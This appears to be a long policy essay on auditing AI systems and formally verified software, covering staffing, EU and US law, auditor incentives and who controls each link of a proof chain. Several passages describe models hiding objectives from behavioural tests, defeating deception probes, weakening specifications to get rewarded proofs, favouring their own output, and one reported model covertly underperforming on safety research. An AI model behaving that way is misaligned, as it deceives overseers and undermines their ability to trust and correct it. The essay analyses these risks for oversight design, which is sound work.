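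The staffing estimates are rougher. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the longer version of the study, takes the number of auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue in other industries and applies it to an American AI industry of $25 billion. Aviation's ratio of about 29 per billion gives some 720 people. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000, and accounting fewer than 30. Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff.

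The nuclear figure looks unreliable. The appendix reports 67 staff per billion dollars, but its own counts of 36 staff and a $0.36 billion market give 100 per billion, or 2,500 in total. Revenue is also a doubtful guide, as the study acknowledges, because a company that doubles its sales does not necessarily have twice as many models to audit.

The study also estimates the staff and time needed for each task, none of which is reading a formal specification. Reviewing a developer's quality management would take one to three people two to eight weeks, while having experts attack a model to test for a critical risk could take 10 to 100 people a month. The study gives no prices, but at the $122,000 salary it uses for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, a month of this testing would cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million in pay.

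### Can behavioural tests support the claims?

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that current auditors could not do what regulators want even with more staff. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and in their view many of these presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. Evaluators mostly observe outputs. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same record as a model that has none, so the record cannot show that the objective is absent.

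A short calculation shows how far this goes. Let h be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and s the probability that such a model passes every test. Suppose a model without one always passes. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is

hs / (hs + 1 − h)

If h is 10 per cent and s is 1, the probability that a model is hiding bad behaviour after it passes the tests is still 10 per cent. It falls to about 5 per cent if s is one half, and to about 1 per cent if s is one tenth. The worse a model is at hiding, the more informative behavioural tests are, and they are worthless if it hides perfectly. Nobody knows s for a frontier model, and some models can already tell tests from real use. Seth and Sankarapu are right that a pass cannot establish that bad behaviour is absent, but it can still be evidence that it is.

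Seth and Sankarapu's claim about the law is less secure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, asks developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer the demand for proof as an "implicit technical assumption", and they acknowledge that regulators may have deliberately chosen to supervise a company's process instead of verifying the result. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts. One of the four was SB 53, which they wrongly say has no civil penalties. It allows up to $1 million per violation. Their main table also lists the same level of access for SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act but rates the gap as worse for SB 53.

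They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One kind is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to predict, say, whether an answer is deceptive. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. In their proposed pilot, a developer would supply a probe and two other kinds of internal evidence. An outside verifier would reproduce all three on protected hardware and publish the outcome even if it failed. They think parts of this are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but not for the largest. They also warn that a developer could train a model specifically to pass the probe.

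#### Would formal proof fill the gap?

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A proof certificate makes the check easy to reproduce. But a proof about the payment gate does not support the claim that the agent behind it is honest, and no one has yet expressed honesty as a formula that could be proved.

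Proof can make some of these claims unnecessary. Since the gate's theorem holds for any agent, a regulator worried about unapproved payments need not know whether this one has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu object that a similar proposal, which limits what an untrusted model can do, establishes something different from what statutes often require. That seems a reason to change what must be established, where a statute allows it. A rule about payments can be stated in terms of effects, but a rule against helping someone make a pathogen is much harder to enforce this way, because the harm may lie in a paragraph of text and no formula separates dangerous text from harmless text.

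### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

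For most of the listed uses, Article 43 lets the supplier assess its own system. A *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state designates and the supplier pays, is involved mainly with some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval. Paying invoices is not on the list, so these rules would not cover the payment gate. An AI controller that decides which districts lose power would probably be on the list, but its supplier would still do the assessment.

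A notified body must examine the technical file, which includes the system's design specifications and test procedures. If a supplier relied on a proof, it would presumably mention this in the file, and a conscientious assessor would ask about the formula. But the Act does not require a formal specification, and no provision specifically requires examination of the proof checker.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including testing for serious risks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires independent external evaluation if they can find a qualified evaluator. The code covers model evaluations but has no specific provisions for checking a proof.

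California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. They must describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire any, so the law does not require anyone to check a specification. It does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer whose framework promised verified safeguards would have to keep that promise. The state's attorney general might therefore have a case against a developer that lied about a proof, but has no routine way to discover the lie.

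New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. It also does not require anyone to examine a specification or a verifier. Brundage discusses the weaknesses of both laws in an interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

Pressure for compulsory audits is growing. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects the auditors to act like accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and compliance with the law. An auditor with that job would examine a specification only if the protocol or the law mentioned one.

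**Licensed verifiers.** Another proposal is for governments to license private *independent verification organisations*. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a version in which the government sets the outcomes and private regulators compete to achieve them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let certified developers cite their certification as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage. Each organisation would have proposed its own auditing methods, so one could have specialised in formal proof, but none would have had to.

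Supporters hope that competition among verifiers will produce better methods than a government agency would. But developers may choose whichever verifier demands least, especially when the certificate protects them in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

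Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It would give the government evaluations to consult, but no stated duty to check a specification or a verifier.
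- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator could presumably ask to see a proof that a developer relied on, but the approval concerns the model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be in the best position to inspect a specification and rerun a checker, though the described powers do not oblige them to. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

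Under a modest amendment to any of these laws, a developer who relies on a formal proof to meet a legal duty would have to give the regulator the theorem, the certificate and the list of assumptions, and pay for someone else to examine them. This would not force anyone to use formal methods, but it might discourage some developers from using them if tests brought less paperwork, so the law would have to require comparable evidence for tests.

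### Paying, choosing and suing the auditor

A developer usually picks its evaluator, negotiates the contract and decides whether to give the evaluator access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may lead evaluators to soften their findings. The best evidence that such arrangements distort results comes from pollution control.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because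 the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors, which the AI field does not have. An expert on biological weapons cannot take over a test for deception, let alone a proof in Rocq. Many people who know frontier models also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and make everyone else on the team disclose them. Critics also object to non-financial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

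An insurer, a regulator's fund, large customers, or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead of the developer. Insurers have a reason to want accurate answers because they pay for accidents. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for studying a catastrophe far beyond that limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend research into these options without choosing one.

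Even when auditors are honest, a developer can get a flawed system passed by shopping around. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20 per cent chance of passing a flawed system, and their errors are independent. A developer who can try all five and publish only a favourable report succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they engage is the obvious remedy, but while audits remain voluntary, a developer who expects a bad result can avoid disclosure by not having an audit.

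A developer can keep looking for an expert who finds the specification adequate. This matters less for the proof, because anyone can recheck it.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest and box-ticking persist in financial auditing despite such reforms.

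#### A wrong certificate

Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, provided that courts can determine what the auditor promised. A European case shows that this can be difficult. The notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions of liability largely to national law.

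A certificate for a verified system could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose an auditor certifies that the payment gate's proof is valid, and the company then loses £9,990 in ten payments of £999. The auditor's statement was true, but the customer probably took it to mean that the money was safe. A useful certificate would therefore name the links the auditor examined, such as the formula, the checker and the installed binary, and the auditor would be accountable for them.

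Heavy liability might drive away the few competent auditors or make them refuse difficult cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Under that protection, an injured person may have nobody to sue if the practice itself was poor. Auditors of formal specifications also have hardly any established practice to follow.

#### Secrets

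Developers have good reasons to keep some information from auditors and the public, such as model weights, customers' data and known weaknesses. Confidential contracts protect this information, but they also let a developer control what outsiders learn. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful.

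Auditors can work on the company's premises or on hardware that hides the company's data from the auditors and the auditors' tests from the company. Anthropic and AISI have tried such hardware with small systems that were not in commercial use. A similar arrangement could suit formal proofs particularly well. The company would publish the specification and keep the code secret, and an auditor would run the checker on protected hardware to confirm that the code meets the specification.

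Publishing the rule also helps thieves, since one who reads that approval starts above £1,000 knows to ask for £999. But the company's staff and suppliers will soon learn the limit anyway, and an outsider who can read the rule may notice the ten-payment loophole before a thief does.

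## When one organisation controls every link

Reading the published rule helps an outsider only if the gate enforces that rule. A company that also runs the checker, the build and the server could publish one rule, enforce another, and hold a valid proof for each.

An organisation *controls* a link if it can change the link without another party being able to notice. Control differs from authorship. A company that publishes its formula no longer controls it, because anyone who kept a copy can spot an edit, while a hosting company may control the running machine even if it wrote none of the gate. To notice a change, the other party needs access to the link, something to compare it with, and enough skill to see that the difference matters.

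### Three ways to build the payment gate

| Link | One company throughout | Company with a contractor | Separated parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Company writes and checks; unpublished | Company writes, contractor reads; unpublished | Company writes, bank and auditor comment; published |
| Specification | Company writes and checks; unpublished | Contractor writes, company checks; unpublished | Contractor writes, auditor checks; published |
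| Model of the code | Company writes and checks; unpublished | Contractor writes and checks; unpublished | Contractor writes, auditor tests it against the code; published |
| Proof | Company's AI writes, company checks; unpublished | Contractor writes, company reruns; unpublished | Contractor writes, bank and auditor rerun; certificate published |
| Checker | Company's private version of a proof assistant | A public proof assistant that others maintain | Two public checkers with different maintainers |
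| Compiled program | Company builds and checks; unpublished | Company builds and checks; unpublished | Company builds, auditor rebuilds; hash published |
| Running machine | Company runs and checks; no outside view | Company runs and checks; no outside view | Company runs, bank checks the attestation |

If one company controls all seven links, the bank has only that company's word for each of them. The company may be honest and very competent, but the bank can't tell.

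Hiring a contractor helps only a little. The contractor would notice a change to the formula during the project, but the company can build a different program after the contractor has left. The contractor has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement, so it might be unable to tell the bank about a change it noticed. From the bank's point of view, the two firms together control everything except the public proof assistant.

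Dividing the links among separate parties makes it hard to change any of them unnoticed, although the company still has the machine in its own building and could attack the chip. A dishonest company needs to control only one link. If that link is the running machine, the company can leave the other six exactly as published and start a gate with a £10,000 limit. The number of open links is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a buyer should ask which link is still closed.

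### The Anthropic and Theorem project

The proofs that Claude wrote about open-source libraries don't fit any of the three columns. Other people wrote the libraries, and the tests that became theorems came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. Rocq checked the proofs, and neither company maintains it. For the 32 libraries with public proofs, neither company controls the specification, the proof or the checker.

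Anthropic withheld the proofs for the other 91, including those where Claude altered the library. An outsider would most want to see these, because a patch can remove a feature instead of repairing it. The project audited the patches itself. The secrecy may have a good reason, since a patch with a proof of which inputs it affects would show an attacker where the bug is in every copy that nobody has updated yet.

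The project does not control the last link, the compiled program that users run. Its theorems are about RISC-V programs that it compiled with extra checks, but most people run x86 copies that somebody else built.

Another part of the project shows why an outside reference is useful. According to OpenNET, the project also generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, with a Verus proof that it conforms to the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof required a formal specification of those semantics, and any mistake in it would have become part of the theorem. The project therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. The comparison is good evidence because CPython is public and Anthropic can't quietly adjust it to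 match.

### How a closed chain goes wrong

People worry about single control for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

When one organisation controls every link, an honest error can spread to all of them. Suppose an engineer wants the gate's limit to be £1,000 and sets it at 100,000, believing that the bank's amount field is in pence. The field is in pounds. The formula, the code and the tests all contain the same wrong number, so the proof succeeds, the tests pass, and the gate allows an unapproved payment of £90,000. A second team that had read the bank's manual for itself would probably have noticed the conflict.

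OpenAI's mathematics papers show how such errors get through. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, many with Lean files. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13 per cent, did not state the theorem their paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three papers within a day over a sign error. Outsiders could compare the papers with the Lean files because OpenAI had published both.

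When a proof fails, the engineers can repair the program or weaken the formula that specifies what it must do. A formula φ′ is weaker than φ if φ implies φ′ but φ′ does not imply φ. Every program that satisfies φ therefore also satisfies φ′. Someone who is allowed to edit the formula freely can always get a proof, because every program satisfies the formula "true".

Real cases would be subtler. Say the company has added a fast route for urgent invoices, and the gate's proof no longer goes through. An engineer with a deadline adds one condition:

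∀S ∀p: (gate(S, p) = pay ∧ amount(p) > 1000 ∧ ¬urgent(p)) → p ∈ S

The proof succeeds again. The edit looks like a clarification, but an agent can now pay any sum by marking the invoice urgent. An AI prover could make the same kind of edit without a deadline. If its developers reward it for accepted proofs and let it edit the statement, training will reinforce such edits even if nobody intends it.

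Axiom, a company that used an AI agent to verify parts of a system called OpenVM, runs the agent's work through Lean's comparator, which rejects a solution whose theorem differs from the one in the challenge file. This prevents the agent from changing the theorem, but a manager could still order a new challenge file, so somebody outside the project should hold a dated copy of the original.

People who control every link can steal without invalidating the proof. They can add their own supplier to the approved list, exempt one account and label the exemption as maintenance, or run a different binary from the one that was verified. The proof also helps them, because customers ask fewer questions about a system described as "verified".

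Control over the gate's rules matters more when the gate governs a powerful AI model instead of a bank account, because whoever writes the rules decides what the model may do and for whom. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to serve an institution while advancing the aims of a few people inside it. Proving that a gate follows its policy does not protect against a hidden exception in the policy itself. A colleague in the same organisation might catch the confusion over pence, but won't stop a chief executive who can dismiss that colleague.

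### One model as author, prover and reviewer

A single AI model can now do most of the work on the chain. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case at Anthropic in which Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's own toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. Given a couple of short prompts, the model proposed 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order in which operations run).

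The bugs were real, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program, without trusting whoever found it. A report that no bugs remain can be trusted only as far as the model's formalisation, and here the same model wrote both the formalisation and the proof.

A finance department may require approval for payments above £1,000 and mean the invoice total, however many transfers it takes. A model that tends to read "payment" as a single transfer writes the formula that way and proves that the system satisfies it. When the same model reviews the formula against the rule, it misreads the word again and reports a match. A fresh conversation removes the earlier reasoning but not the tendency, which comes from training. The kernel can't detect this common-mode failure because the proof is valid.

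In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when compelled. Friedman thinks Lean mechanises the sceptic's role but is an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic. In software, it is easier to see what is lost. The kernel checks every step of the proof, but if the person who wrote the statement being proved also reviews it, nobody else questions whether it is the right statement.

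Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

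Models also tend to favour their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 as judges of news summaries. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

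These experiments used older models on multiple-choice questions and summaries, so I would not carry the percentages over to formal specifications.

 The closest evidence on specifications is GPT-5.3-Codex's approval of about a quarter of its own wrong ones.

Besides shared error, there is the risk that a model covertly does poor work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on safety research than on matched research into capabilities. If a model did this while writing a specification, asking the same model to review it would hardly help.

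A reviewer from another developer removes the favouritism and some of the overlap, and a person who checks the right step can remove more. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a project in which a human chooses the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, while AI agents write the proofs and criticise their own output. The human therefore checks what the kernel can't. This suits a project with one main theorem, but a company with a thousand rules would need a thousand careful readings.

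### The case for a single builder

Supporters of integration can point to the best results in the field. Anthropic, which published Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, says it took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines that no human has read, and Novaknown reports that six checkers accept it. Anthropic built the model that wrote both proofs, yet nobody has to take the company's word for either theorem. Supporters can fairly ask why the author's motives should matter for a proof about an invoice if they don't matter for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

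The Riemann hypothesis has almost no links besides its proof, because mathematicians settled what it says in the nineteenth century and it does not have to run on a server. The payment gate's safety also depends on the rule, the environment model, the binary and the machine, all of which a proof certificate takes as given. A company that controls those can give the bank a valid certificate even if the gate is unsafe.

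The argument about interfaces is harder to answer. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on end-to-end verification, gives the example of an application that reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The team that verified the application assumes this returns a safe default value. The team that verified the compiler treats it as undefined behaviour, which allows the compiler to do anything afterwards, including deleting the application's safety checks. Both proofs are valid, but the combined system is unsafe because they rest on different assumptions.

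In symbols, let S₁ be what the user wants, S₂ the meaning of the programming language and S₃ the behaviour of the hardware. One proof gives S₂ → S₁ and the other gives S₃ → S₂. Joined in a single proof assistant, they yield

S₃ → S₁

and S₂ drops out. If it contained a mistake that mattered, one of the two proofs would have failed. But if the second team proved S₃ → S₂′, with a slightly different S₂′, nothing follows until somebody also proves S₂′ → S₂. Every boundary between separate teams can hide a gap like this. An end-to-end proof leaves only the top and bottom specifications to trust, and an auditor can skip the middle ones, which may be as long as a book. The essay's author helped to build a working example, an internet-connected light bulb with one proof covering all its digital parts.

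This argument seems right, but it supports having a single proof more than having a single owner. Several organisations can write parts of a proof in the same system, and the kernel will reject the combined proof if the parts don't fit together, though a single team will usually find the coordination easier. The two specifications that remain are the ones a single owner could abuse, since for the gate they are the company's rule and its description of the machine. Integration therefore makes most sense in the middle of the chain, with outside scrutiny most useful for the specifications at its two ends.

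The last argument is that outsiders may not be able to do the job. OpenNET puts the proofs in the Anthropic and Theorem project at about 180 million lines, and few people outside such a project have worked with its processor model. A weak audit can delay a repair or reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful. An auditor doesn't need to read the proofs, however, and can work on the company's premises where access is the obstacle. Outsiders would still have to learn how the bank works to judge whether its interface works as the model says, and a developer with one very good team may be better at this than any auditor it could hire. The developer's skill protects against honest errors, but not against deliberate wrongdoing by the developer itself.

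### Dividing the work

Accountants have long used *separation of duties*, under which the clerk who enters an invoice may not also approve it. The equivalent for a verified system is that whoever writes the proof may not edit the formula, and whoever approves the formula does not report to the person waiting for the proof. Anthropic divides some of its security work this way. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that outside security firms help sort the vulnerabilities Claude finds in open-source software and notify its maintainers.

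Blockchain companies have gone further with zkVMs, programs that run other programs and produce a short cryptographic proof that the run was correct. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* describes its work on Pico, a zkVM written by Brevis. Nethermind verifies Pico against the official RISC-V specification in Lean, with support from the Ethereum Foundation. None of these parties could change the whole chain unnoticed.

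The arrangement also shows the drawbacks of separation. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean code behind an announcement about SP1, a zkVM from Succinct, and listed what the code assumes and proves. Besides the usual assumptions about Lean's kernel, the announced result relies on the mechanism that connects statements proved about different components, on memory consistency, and on certain lookup tables. Several of these are interfaces, where we would expect problems if the argument for integration is right. Nethermind has also worked on SP1, OpenVM and Pico, and its later work builds on the earlier, so its mistakes may carry over from one rival product to another.

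### Publishing, and reasons not to

The Foundation could make its list because the proofs were public. Once the specification, certificate and assumptions exist, publishing them takes little work and ends the company's control of those links.

Organisations can have good reasons for secrecy, though. An attacker can use a list of assumptions to find what the proof doesn't cover. A specification can reveal how a customer's business works, and a proof about patched code can expose the original bug before most users have installed the patch. A bank would be right to refuse to publish its fraud detection rules. But developers can also use security as an excuse for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell when they are doing so.

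A *hash commitment* offers a middle way. The company picks a long random string r, joins it to the formula φ, and publishes only the fingerprint

c = H(r, φ)

Later the company shows r and φ to an auditor or a court, which recomputes c. In practice the company can't find another formula that gives the same c, so it can't weaken φ and claim that the weaker version was the original. The random string is necessary because the formula is short. Without it, a thief could compute the fingerprints of a £1,000 limit, a £2,000 limit and so on until one matched c.

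Anthropic (2026) keeps a ledger of this kind for software vulnerabilities, with 7,349 entries in early November. Until a project's maintainers know about a finding, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay, marked as withdrawn, so it can't silently remove an embarrassing entry. A commitment prevents the company from changing what it wrote down without detection, but it doesn't make the formula a good one or force the company to reveal it.

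In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022), Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues showed how one party can use cryptography to convince another that a logical formula has no solution without revealing the proof. They suggested using this to prove that secret programs are safe. The verifier still has to know that the secret program is the one in use.

### Checkers and rivals

A buyer who reruns a proof should be able to choose a checker that the seller doesn't pay for. More verification tools are becoming public. Certora (2025) released the source code of its prover for blockchain programs. John Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that &Truth, a new company, will build on Lean and release its basic libraries as open source.

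Making a checker's code open doesn't determine who pays its maintainers. &Truth has not named its investors. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, describes another verification start-up whose backers include the fund of an early investor in Anthropic. None of this implies that anyone has tampered with a checker, and funders will always overlap in a small field. But if a few AI companies and their investors pay for most of the checkers, they can withdraw funding from an inconvenient one without touching its code. Grants from several governments, foundations and customers would reduce that risk, but would require more committees and duplicate some work.

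Rival AI laboratories are the most skilled outsiders, and they have a motive to find fault. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. For verified systems, rival laboratories could similarly write second versions of each other's specifications or attack each other's checkers.

A rival that reviews a laboratory's work may exaggerate its findings or learn trade secrets. Two laboratories that review each other every year may also become lenient, since each expects the other to review it next. Sending every finding to a regulator and the reviewed laboratory at the same time would make leniency riskier. The two laboratories' models may still misinterpret the same sentence in the same way, so a person should read it too.

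### When the parties distrust each other

Some designs assume that the other side will cheat if it can. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), Robert Trager distinguishes two kinds of verification. In the first, which is the usual kind in computer science, people verify a system that they control. In the second, somebody else controls the system and tries to signal that it has the right properties, which adds problems of trust and missing information to the technical ones.

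Trager cares about the second task because of competition. If two developers are racing and a discovery makes AI safer at every level of performance, each may trade the added safety for more performance and end up less safe than the discovery would have allowed. If each could verify that the other was not making this trade, both could keep the added safety. Trager suggests that within a country, the companies that supply computing power could act as intermediaries for regulators, as banks do in finance.

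Arms control offers a method for the equipment itself, which is to have both sides develop it together. A state that lets inspectors measure a warhead wants a device that reveals no secrets, and the inspectors want accurate results. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurement and displays only a pass or a fail.

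Random choice then protects against a rigged device. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors pick one to use and five others to take apart. If the host has rigged one, it ends up in use with a probability of 1 in 10, and the inspectors find it half the time. Rigging more doesn't help the host:

| Devices rigged | Chance that a rigged one is in use and the inspectors find none |
|---|---|
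| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 5% |

A bank and a company could choose the payment gate's hardware in the same way. The method depends on the inspectors recognising a rigged device when they take it apart, which is much harder with a modern chip than with a simple radiation counter.

Proposals for AI agreements between states combine several such checks. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer records the training run, and inspectors later test whether the record explains the snapshots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat several layers at once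 to cheat.

Many of these technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. Baker and colleagues warn that such monitoring would itself need safeguards against abuse of power. Formal proof would suit the small programs inside the monitoring devices, because each state could rerun the certificate on its own checker. The two states would still have to agree on what the devices should report and find a factory they both trusted.
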